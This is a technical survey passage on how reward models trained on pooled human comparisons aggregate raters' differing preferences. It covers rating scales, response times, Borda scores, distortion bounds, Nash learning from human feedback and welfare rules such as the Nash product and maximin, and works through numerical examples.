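Even for one rater, noise is a doubtful unit for measuring how strongly she cares. Suppose she compares two answers that differ only in a misspelt name, and then a safe drug dosage with an obviously lethal one. She picks the better answer 98% of the time in both cases, so the model fits a gap of $\log(0.98/0.02)$, or 3.9, to each. If the lethal dosage is buried in a page of correct pharmacology, she may pick the safe answer only 60% of the time, for a gap of 0.4. The misspelling then appears almost ten times as important as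 the hidden danger. Consistent choices show that a difference is easy to judge, which can be true of both trivial and grave differences.

Forced choices also don't show whether the rater would have minded the other response. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. They accepted 65% of the responses, and on 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority of the three people who judged them. The sample is small and acceptability is a crude measure, but a rater who accepts both X and Y may lose little when the developer picks the one they like less.

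*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise vary between responses. It proves that scaling the rewards and the noise together leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the rewards. To set the scale, it adds judgments of single responses against two fixed thresholds. If the model is fitted separately to each rater, these judgments provide a common unit only if the thresholds mark the same levels of utility for everyone.

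### A shared rating scale

Asking everyone to score responses from 0 to 100 has the same problem. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) examined averaged ratings, then the standard way to evaluate machine-written text, and pointed out that one person may give scores between 0 and 10 while another stays between 90 and 100. This difference in level cancels out if both people rate every response, but not if they rate different ones. A difference in spread doesn't cancel in either case. If Hana uses the whole scale and Ivo stays between 45 and 55, her preferences dominate the average.

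Building on a 2003 result by Boutilier, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give conditions under which averaging works. Everyone must agree on which outcomes are best and worst, and on the utility of each. They think this is plausible in machine translation, where an evaluator can show all raters a correct and an incorrect translation, but not in open-ended conversation. Hana and Ivo fail the first condition if X and Y are the only options, since the best outcome for one is the worst for the other. Even when people agree on the best and worst outcomes, the second condition assumes that moving from worst to best is worth the same to each of them.

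Coarse scales can also misrepresent one person's preferences. Suppose a rater scores responses from 1 to 5 by rounding their utility up to a whole number. One model's responses are always worth 3, so they score 3. Half of another model's responses are worth 2.1 and score 3, and the other half are worth 3.1 and score 4. The second model has the higher average score, 3.5 against 3, but the lower average utility, 2.6 against 3.

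Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the standard method, averaging ratings on a five-point scale, on stories by GPT-3 models of different sizes. They expected five preferences, such as one for larger models over smaller ones, but the average ratings showed only two. When annotators instead estimated the probability that they would prefer one model's stories to another's, their answers showed all five. These probabilities avoid the problems of averaging scores, but they describe how often a person prefers one model, not how much the difference matters to them.

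### Correcting each rater's scale

With enough scores from each person, a developer can estimate how that person uses the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, did this for 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored language-model responses from 0 to 100. Raj first trained a single reward model $\hat r$ on the pooled preferences, then fitted a slope $a_i$ and an offset $b_i$ for each rater:

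$$\text{score}_i(x)=a_i\,\hat r(x)+b_i+\text{error}$$

Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so the method shrinks each rater's slope and offset towards the average, more strongly when there is less information about the rater. The table shows the root mean squared error in predicting scores not used in the fit.

| Adjustment to the reward model's output | Error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
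| One slope and offset for everybody | 25.52 |
| Separate slope and offset for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate values, pulled towards the average | 23.33 |

The last method reduces the error by 8.58% compared with a single adjustment for everybody. In a similar test on PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the reduction was 9.66%.

Most of the gain on PRISM comes from the offsets, which reduce the error by 7.46% on their own, while the slopes alone reduce it by 0.74%. The offsets matter least for a sum, because they cancel when the same people judge every option. The slopes matter for the common unit, but they are hard to interpret. If Hana's slope is twice Ivo's, she may care twice as much, or she may just spread her scores more widely over the scale. Raj finds that the slopes vary mainly because raters differ, rather than because individual ratings are noisy, but this doesn't show which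 explanation is right.

If we divided each rater's scores by that rater's slope, we would be assuming that everyone cares equally. Whitfill and Slocum made a similar assumption when they divided dollar amounts by their standard deviation. Leaving the slopes alone would instead require us to assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way.

The correction also can't represent disagreement about which response is better. Every rater's predicted scores come from the same $\hat r$, so all raters with a positive slope have the same ranking. The method predicted the preferred response in 68.34% of pairs both before and after the individual corrections. Pulling estimates towards the average also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. A rater with unusually strong preferences and few ratings would look more typical than they are, and Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters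 when extreme views matter to the decision.

### Do inconsistent raters want different things?

Differences in consistency would be less of a problem if they were unrelated to what raters prefer, but the harm ratings in PluriHarms suggest that they are related. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of ratings that the same person gave to similar prompts. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms and 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM.

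In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm an average of 13.19 points lower, and inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65.

If the same pattern holds for comparisons, adding up separate Bradley–Terry fits would make a model stricter about harm than the raters' utilities justify, because consistent raters have larger fitted values and so count for more in the sum. The study measured consistency in scores rather than choices, so it doesn't establish this. Part of the correlation may also come from the scale itself, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for a 15-point gap.

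A developer can't easily screen for the problem. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

Their examples also cast doubt on treating inconsistency as random error around a fixed utility. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two equivalent requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The researchers classified 44 cases in which PRISM participants had given identical content very different scores, and judged that 25 involved no real preference and 14 involved a preference constructed on the spot.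 A fitted difference near zero would be right for someone who doesn't care how a model says hello, but for a rater who reacts to the wording of a dangerous request, it would be a poor measure of how much is at stake.

### Grades and agreement

Graded labels can show which of a rater's preferences are stronger. If Hana calls X much better than Y but another response only slightly better than its rival, her preference for X over Y is the stronger one. Under some assumptions, enough such rankings determine her utility function apart from its zero point and unit, without asking her to choose between gambles. Ivo's grades can determine his utility function in the same way, but they don't show whether his "much better" means as much as hers.

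*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed around this limit. It ranks comparisons by apparent strength within groups where strength signals should be comparable, such as one annotator's labels, then trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps. Because the method needs only the order within each group, it doesn't assume that two annotators use a grade in the same way.

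They tested it on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 crowdworkers and four annotations per comparison, and measured accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Using each worker's own grades (slight or clear) improved accuracy over the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit by 0.6 percentage points, a gain that was not statistically significant. Using the level of agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points.

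Agreement among raters is the more useful signal for training, but it doesn't measure how much any individual cares. Ana, Ben and Chloe split two to one over the direct and cautious policies whether Ana's stake is 10 or 1. Dollar amounts would at least put raters' answers in a shared unit, though the value of a dollar depends on a rater's wealth.

### What response times add

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this pattern to estimate average utility. They assume that a rater accumulates noisy evidence about two responses and chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold on either side. This is the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. The evidence drifts towards the preferred response at a rate equal to the utility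 difference $v$. If $c$ is the threshold and $s$ is the noise in the evidence, then

$$P(\text{picks preferred})=\sigma\!\left(\frac{2cv}{s^2}\right),\qquad \text{average time}=\frac{c}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{cv}{s^2}\right)$$

Echenique and colleagues set $s$ to 1, which makes the consistency factor $2c$. A more cautious rater, with a higher threshold, is therefore more consistent. Response times help because caution slows a rater down, while a strong preference speeds the rater up. In our example, Hana takes about seven times as long as Ivo on average. Combining the response times with the choices recovers her utility difference of 1 and his of 2, so the sum correctly favours Y.

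This depends on setting $s$ to 1 for both of them. Multiplying $v$, $c$ and $s$ by the same number changes neither formula, so another Hana fits the data equally well:

| | Utility difference | Threshold | Noise | Picks preferred | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 95% | 1.36 |
| Hana, with noisier evidence | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 95% | 1.36 |
| Ivo | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 88% | 0.19 |

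If the second row is true, X has the larger total. With response times, we can separate caution from strength of preference, but we still measure strength in units of each rater's own noise. A rater's overall speed also affects the measured strength. If two raters make the same choices but one does everything four times as fast, the model assigns the faster rater twice the utility difference.

Echenique and colleagues work with anonymous data, where each rater may contribute only one choice. They therefore assume that everyone has the same threshold, which they describe as equivalent to a common level of randomness in the Bradley–Terry model. If the developer knows who gave each label, that assumption makes the raters' separate fits comparable without response times. The response times are needed because the raters are anonymous, and the common unit comes from the assumption. If thresholds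 vary, the estimated threshold approaches that of the least cautious raters. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate threshold for each observable group, such as the users of one labelling interface.

They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated preferences had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the target, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Ordinary pooled fitting levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. But the target was the average of separate Bradley–Terry fits to each participant's choices, so it mixed how strongly people care with how consistently they choose. The test therefore can't show whether the method gives the right weight to people who care more.

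Response times may be less informative for language-model feedback. In their experiment, Kaufmann and colleagues found them a poor signal of preference strength, even when comparing times only within each annotator. They suspect that MultiPref's extra questions, such as requests to justify a choice, obscured the time people spent deciding.

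## Does training on pooled comparisons maximise the sum at all?

If every rater chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with a consistency of 1, the obstacle to adding up Hana's and Ivo's rewards disappears. Even then, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons may not rank responses by their average utility.

### A majority that cares less

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A by 2, and 40% prefer response B by 4. The average utility of B is higher by 0.4, since $0.6\times2-0.4\times4=-0.4$. If each comparison comes from a randomly chosen rater, the probability that A wins is

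$$0.6\,\sigma(2)+0.4\,\sigma(-4)=0.6\times0.881+0.4\times0.018=0.536$$

The pooled reward model therefore scores A higher than B, by about 0.14. More data would only make this estimate more precise.

This happens because the logistic function flattens as preferences get stronger. Someone who prefers a response by 2 picks it 88% of the time, and doubling the preference to 4 raises this only to 98%. If all the stakes were a tenth as large, the curve would be almost straight, and B would win 51% of comparisons. The winner switches from A to B when the stakes shrink to about two thirds of their original size. If the stakes were ten times as large, nearly everyone would always pick their favourite, and A would win 60% of comparisons, as in a vote. Pooled training is therefore closest to maximising the sum when raters choose fairly randomly.

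The loss from picking the wrong response has no upper limit. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of people prefer the first option by 1, and the other 30% prefer the second by a larger amount. The first option wins more than 51% of comparisons no matter how large that amount is.

They also work out how pooled training weights people when responses have many features. They assume that rater $i$'s utility is linear in the features, with weights $\theta_i$, and that the feature differences $x$ between paired responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to

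$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[w_i\,\theta_i\big],\qquad w_i=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma'(x\cdot\theta_i)\big]$$

The slope $\sigma'$ is largest when a rater is equally likely to choose either option, so raters who are often unsure get a larger $w_i$. Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that as a rater's preferences get stronger, $w_i$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\lVert\theta_i\rVert$, so the product $w_i\theta_i$ levels off instead of vanishing. Raters with extremely strong preferences therefore count about as much as raters with strong ones. This is a milder effect than the one Aouad and colleagues conclude, which is that, in the limit, pooled training ignores the people who care most.

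Changing the fitting method can't solve the problem if the labels are anonymous. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.14 would also choose A 53.6% of the time, and in that population A does have the higher average utility. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

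### Ranking by win rate

With more than two responses, the pooled reward model ranks them by Borda score, the share of its comparisons that each response wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data that compares every pair equally often and a reward model that can give each response any score.

The proof is short. At the best fit, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each reward is zero. If $p(a\succ b)$ is the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$, this means that for every response $a$

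$$\sum_b p(a\succ b)=\sum_b\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

where we count a comparison of $a$ with itself as half a win. The left side is $a$'s Borda score times the number of responses. The right side is an increasing function of $r(a)$, and it is the same function for every response because the sum always runs over the same alternatives. A higher Borda score therefore means a higher reward. If some response always wins, there is no finite best fit, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which doesn't change the ranking.

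We can see how this differs from ranking by average utility in an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Two equally large groups of raters compare responses P, Q and S:

| Response | Utility for first group | Utility for second group | Average utility | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 53.6% |
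| Q | 1 | 9 | 5 | 51.1% |
| S | 4 | 4 | 4 | 45.2% |

Q has the highest average utility and wins more than half of its comparisons with each of the others, 50.2% against P and 52.0% against S. But P beats S 57.5% of the time, which gives P the highest Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues show more generally that pooled training can get the ranking wrong even when the majority of labels agrees with average utility on every pair.

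The ranking of P and Q also depends on how often S appears in the data. If developers draw P and Q equally often, Q comes first when S makes up 2% of the responses drawn, and P comes first when S makes up 4%. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data wouldn't help. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

They looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the answer options as responses, split participants by political leaning, and estimated each group's utilities from how often it chose each option. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136 of them. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. The calculations use survey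 answers, not judgments of model responses, but they show that the effect doesn't require unusual preferences.

Borda scores can also favour responses that nobody likes much. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but win 50.3% of their comparisons against each alternative, so pooled training ranks them first.

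If raters choose without noise, the Borda score replaces each person's utility from a response with the share of alternatives that the person likes less. The strength of a person's preference between two responses then counts only if they rank other responses between the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot give less of this information, although a minority badly needs it. But the researchers also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A rule that limits the influence of strong preferences gives some protection against this, but it no longer maximises the sum.

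Training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, given some mild conditions on that distribution's shape. These assumptions are plausible for momentary lapses of judgment but less so for lasting differences in taste, because someone who dislikes hedging will mark down every hedged response, and because people disagree more about some responses than others.

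The same analysis applies to anything else that affects labels but is missing from the data, such as the instructions the raters followed. In some comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, raters chose the more helpful response, and in others they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this dataset and tested them on prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

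Their own method estimates a range of values for each response instead of a single number. When they scored responses by the bottom of this range, one version gave the harmful answer the higher score 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for ordinary training on both sets of labels. This method detects disagreement and avoids responses that might be very bad, which is a different aim from maximising average utility.

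### How a reward model can overrule everyone

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can give each response any score. Real reward models have to generalise from the features of responses, which can lead to a worse failure. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, standard fitting can rank one response above another even though every rater prefers the second.

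Their proof uses six responses with two features each. For a numerical example, we can suppose that 75% of raters give the features weights of 1 and 3, and the other 25% give them weights of −1 and 0. Each rater compares every pair once and always picks the response with the higher utility.

| Response | Features | Utility for the 75% | Utility for the 25% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 1.51 |
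| a′ | 1.9, 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 1.44 |
| b | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.80 |
| b′ | 0.9, 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.72 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.07 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the reward model scores c higher. Most of the comparisons are between responses from different pairs (a and a′, b and b′, c and c′), and all of these split 75 to 25. To fit them, the model places b and b′ about halfway between the other two pairs, which it can do with weights of about 0.71 on the first feature and only 0.08 on the second. Since c′ has slightly less of the first feature than c, it gets a lower reward.

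No sum of the raters' utilities with positive weights can produce this fitted reward, because any such sum would put c′ first. Reproducing it takes a weight of about 0.03 on the majority's utility and about −0.69 on the minority's, so a gain for the minority in effect lowers the reward.

Ge and colleagues show that replacing the logistic loss with another convex loss doesn't prevent such cases. They also construct a rule that never overrules a unanimous preference and follows the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward can do so. It chooses among the rankings that linear rewards can produce, favouring responses that beat the most alternatives by majority vote.

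The result shows only that a violation is possible. In practice, training also adjusts the features, which makes the reward model more flexible than the linear one in the proof. A flexible enough model would produce the Borda ranking, which respects unanimity. But every reward model has limited flexibility, so its ranking may not match the raters' even when they all agree.

### How much average utility can be lost

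*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility can be lost by learning from comparisons alone. It assumes that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that all raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same consistency $\beta$. A method's distortion is the best policy's average utility divided by that of the policy the method learns from unlimited comparisons, taken for the population of raters that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means that it may achieve only half the best policy's average utility.

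Setting $\beta=4$ puts the case of A and B on this scale. The 60% then value A at 0.5 and B at 0, while the 40% value B at 1 and A at 0. The averages are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33.

If each rater provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many responses. This is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. To see why, take $\beta=4.6$ and suppose that 18.7% of raters value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 81.3% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority almost always picks the special response, the majority leans slightly against it, and overall it wins half of its comparisons. All the other comparisons are also even. The data therefore contain no clue about which response is special,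 and any method will probably choose one of the others. But the special response has an average utility of 0.187, and the others have 0.081, which is 2.3 times lower.

If each rater makes several comparisons, an elaborate method might find the special response by tracking which answers come from the same person. The bound still holds for the standard methods, and for any other method that rarely chooses a response that loses a majority vote against every alternative.

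Pooled training has a higher worst case. When the policy can move freely, its distortion is at most the square of the expression above.

| $\beta$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for pooled training lies between the last two columns. Gölz and colleagues show that, for large $\beta$, this worst case is at least about $\beta$, which is twice the best possible guarantee. They regard 2.34 as a reasonable worst case if raters make about one mistake in a hundred when comparing the best response with the worst.

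### A policy that no other policy beats

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It compares responses in a game rather than scoring them separately. Two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that raters prefer that player's response minus the probability that they prefer the opponent's. The method trains a player's equilibrium policy, which no other policy beats on average.

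In the example with P, Q and S, Q wins more than half of its comparisons with each of the others, so Nash learning always gives Q, however often S appears in the data, as long as every pair appears sometimes. Nash learning can also handle majority preferences that go in a circle, as they did with the cautious, direct and refusing policies. If the three majorities are equally large, it gives each response a third of the time.

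The proof of its guarantee compares the logistic curve with two straight lines. The curve's slope at zero is ¼, and its average slope between 0 and $\beta$ is $\ell=(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \beta\Big(\frac u4-\ell v\Big)$$

Let $\pi$ be the Nash policy, $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest average utility, and $U$ the average utility of a policy. Since no policy beats $\pi$, it wins at least half of its comparisons with $\pi^*$. Averaging the inequality over raters and responses gives

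$$0\le\beta\Big(\frac{U(\pi)}4-\ell\,U(\pi^*)\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{U(\pi^*)}{U(\pi)}\le\frac1{4\ell}$$

and $1/(4\ell)$ is the best possible guarantee from before.

This limits the loss in average utility but doesn't remove it. With only A and B available, Nash learning also picks A, because A wins 53.6% of comparisons. The two methods can differ only when there are at least three responses or when the policy has to stay close to the original model.

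### Staying close to the original model

Gölz and colleagues replace the usual KL penalty with a limit on the distance from the reference model, and compare each method with the best policy within the limit. They prove the two versions are equivalent for this purpose. The guarantee for Nash learning stays the same, but the worst case for pooled training grows at least exponentially with $\beta$.

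This can happen, for example, in a population with $\beta=10$. Nearly all raters value response $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0, but two in every ten thousand value $b$ at 1 and both $a$ and $c$ at 0. Suppose almost every comparison involving $a$ or $b$ is against $c$. The majority nearly always picks $c$, so the minority's votes are enough to give $b$ a slightly higher win rate than $a$. Pooled training therefore gives $b$ a higher reward than $a$.

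This wouldn't matter if the policy could switch to $c$, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference model almost never produces $c$ and splits its responses evenly between $a$ and $b$. A policy that has to stay close to the reference model may be able to choose freely between $a$ and $b$ but unable to produce $c$ often. Pooled training then leads it to $b$, whose average utility is 0.0002, when $a$ would give about 0.1. That is a ratio of about 500, whereas Nash learning guarantees a ratio of at most 5.

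The example requires the compared responses to be very different from those the reference model gives. Developers can reduce this mismatch by following Lambert's advice to compare responses from a recent version of the model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad pooled training can be when the compared responses have the same distribution as the reference model's, a case for which they have only the lower bound of about $\beta$.

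The distortion of pooled training also depends on how developers pair responses. If they choose the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large for any $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same Bradley–Terry formula to users' comparisons, shows new and highly ranked models more often. Its top model could therefore be much less useful to the average user than another model on the list.

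### Where the common unit enters

These results assume that utilities can be compared across people, which labels can't establish. Giving everyone a range from 0 to 1 and the same $\beta$ allows some people to care less than others, but it assumes that everyone has the same unit and the same maximum stake. We can infer only the product of consistency ($\beta$) and utility from labels, so a different assumption about $\beta$ can change whether pooled training makes the right choice. Suppose the 40% who prefer B are twice as consistent as the others and prefer B by only 2. They give the same labels as before, but A now has the higher average utility, so pooled training chooses correctly.

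Where each rater's utility is set to zero also affects the ratio, but not which response has the higher sum. Suppose the 60% value A at 1 and B at 0.5, instead of 0.5 and 0. They prefer A just as strongly and the labels are the same, but the averages become 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, and the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.17. A distortion of 2.34 therefore has a clear meaning only if zero marks the same kind of outcome for everyone, such as a useless response.

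### A guarantee for each group

A policy with a good average may still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee for Nash learning to many groups by letting the policy depend on a user's groups. Each group's average utility is then within the same factor of what the best single policy for that group would give, apart from an error that shrinks with more data.

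This would be easy if the groups didn't overlap, because developers could train a separate policy for each. But a user may be both a nurse and a Spanish speaker, and can receive only one response. Training a policy for every combination of $K$ groups could require $2^K$ policies, each with little data. The algorithm instead keeps one policy per group, combines the policies of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them from that user's single comparison. The data it needs for a given level of error grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

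The guarantee improves when a group's members want similar things. If nearly all of them share a favourite response, and the policy can give it without moving too far from the reference model, the group's distortion approaches 1. For instance, if the developer knew which users were in the 60% and which in the 40%, everyone could get the response they prefer. For a group with no such agreement, the worst-case distortion is still about $\beta/2$.

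Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the results on held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The test treats ratings as utilities on a common scale, so it too is affected by people using scales differently.

The developer must also choose the groups before training and know which ones each user belongs to, both during training and when the model answers. A minority that isn't one of these groups gets no guarantee of its own, and a developer who has to give everyone the same policy can't use the method.

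### Learning the average with information about raters

Shirali and colleagues ask what a developer should aim for when one policy has to serve everyone. They assume several types of rater, each with its own reward function. Choices reveal each type's rewards only up to a constant, so adding a constant to one type's rewards shouldn't change how a sensible rule ranks responses. They prove that, under mild conditions, any rule that meets this requirement and scores a response using only each type's reward for it must be a weighted sum, which excludes maximin, for example.

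The argument resembles the earlier ones based on unit comparability, with the common unit coming from the assumption that all types choose with the same amount of noise. It doesn't require equal weights. Shirali and colleagues choose the average because they think unequal weights need a strong justification, although they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

To learn this average, the developer needs some information about who gave which label. Even two labels from each person help, because they can distinguish populations that single labels can't. If a person's two labels on the same pair are independent apart from that person's preferences, they agree 86% of the time in the population split between A and B, and 50% of the time in the population where everyone prefers A by 0.14.

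Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much the reward gap $\Delta$ varies between raters, then correct the formula for the share of raters who choose a response:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap, and ordinary training leaves out the second term. The correction is approximate, so it may not find the best policy. In a small simulation with three types of rater, ordinary training favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

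A developer who gets a label from every type on every pair can do better by using only the pairs on which all types agree. If the types are equally common, the odds that they all choose the first response, rather than all choosing the second, are

$$\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u}$$

so the unanimous labels reveal the sum of the gaps. Ana, Ben and Chloe have stakes of +10, −6 and −3 in the direct policy. If one point of utility equals one unit of reward, they would agree by chance about once in 6,200 comparisons. In those rare cases, they would choose the direct policy $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as often as the cautious one. The method gives the right answer in the end, but it throws away nearly all the data.

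Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a loss function that trains the policy directly from such labels is guaranteed to converge to the best policy only if it ignores every pair on which the types disagree. Developers can avoid this waste by fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the results, but they must then train and store several models.

In a test on the language model Llama-3-8B, the researchers simulated three types of rater, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium-length. Training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the policy's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed. The improvement therefore doesn't account for the number of labels needed to reach unanimity, which could be very large for raters as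 divided as Ana and Ben.

### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues works with anonymous labels but assumes that people's deviations from the average utility are symmetric, so that for every person who likes a response more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. Under this assumption, the response that wins most comparisons between two also has the higher average utility. The method therefore fits the reward function to agree with as many labels as possible, without giving extra credit for large reward gaps.

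Two groups of equal size are always symmetric about their average, so the assumption holds for P, Q and S. The sign estimator ranks them Q, P, S, in order of average utility, whereas pooled training on equally common pairs put P first. The assumption fails for A and B. A's utility minus B's averages −0.4, with 60% of people 2.4 above this average and 40% of people 3.6 below it. The sign estimator therefore picks A, as ordinary training does, even though B has the higher average utility. The Pell Grant example also has a large majority that cares a little and a small minority that cares a lot, so the method can't be relied on to protect such minorities.

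Maximising the number of correct labels is also computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues replace the count with a smooth approximation that gets steeper during training. They tested it on 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, using 200 simulated people, each a language model given a summary of a real person's survey answers. With 200,000 labels, the angle between the estimated preferences and the true average fell from 63° under ordinary training to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked wrongly fell from about 12% to 8%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that uses rater IDs to sort people into two, three or five groups.

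The simulated preferences didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from it. But an angle of 41° is still a large error. Language models simulating survey respondents may also disagree less than real people do. As in the test of response times, the target was based on each person's choice probabilities, so it didn't separate how strongly they preferred an option from how consistently they chose it.

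## Which aggregation rules need weaker assumptions than the sum?

Better training methods can bring a model closer to the policy with the highest average utility, but that target still requires a common unit of utility across raters, which can't be recovered from their labels. A developer who doesn't want to assume a common unit can choose a different target. Several well-known rules need less information about how people's utilities compare, and they give very different results when applied to the choice between the direct policy D and the cautious policy C.

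### Six rules for one choice

Let $p$ be the probability that the model follows D, and suppose each person's less preferred policy is worth zero to them. Ana's expected value is then $10p$, Ben's is $6(1-p)$ and Chloe's is $3(1-p)$.

The sum is $10p+9(1-p)=9+p$, which is largest at $p=1$. If we first rescale each person's utility to run from 0 to 1, the sum becomes $p+2(1-p)=2-p$, which is largest at $p=0$.

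The Nash product multiplies people's gains instead of adding them:

$$10p\cdot 6(1-p)\cdot 3(1-p)=180\,p\,(1-p)^2$$

Its derivative is $180(1-p)(1-3p)$, so the best choice is $p=1/3$.

Maximin maximizes the lowest utility. Chloe's utility is never higher than Ben's, so only hers and Ana's matter. Ana's utility rises with $p$ and Chloe's falls, so the minimum is highest where they are equal. Solving $10p=3(1-p)$ gives $p=3/13$, where both have about 2.3. With rescaled utilities, the condition is $p=1-p$, so $p=1/2$.

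A maximal lottery is the unbeaten policy that Nash learning from human feedback aims for. Two of the three raters prefer C, so $p=0$. Nash learning is unrelated to the Nash product.

| Rule | Chance of D | With Ben's scale doubled | With Chloe's scale doubled | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | A common unit |
| Sum of rescaled utilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | Equal ranges |
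| Nash product | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | A zero point for each person |
| Maximin | 3/13 | 3/13 | 3/8 | Comparable levels |
| Maximin on rescaled utilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Equal ranges |
| Maximal lottery | 0 | 0 | 0 | Only who prefers what |

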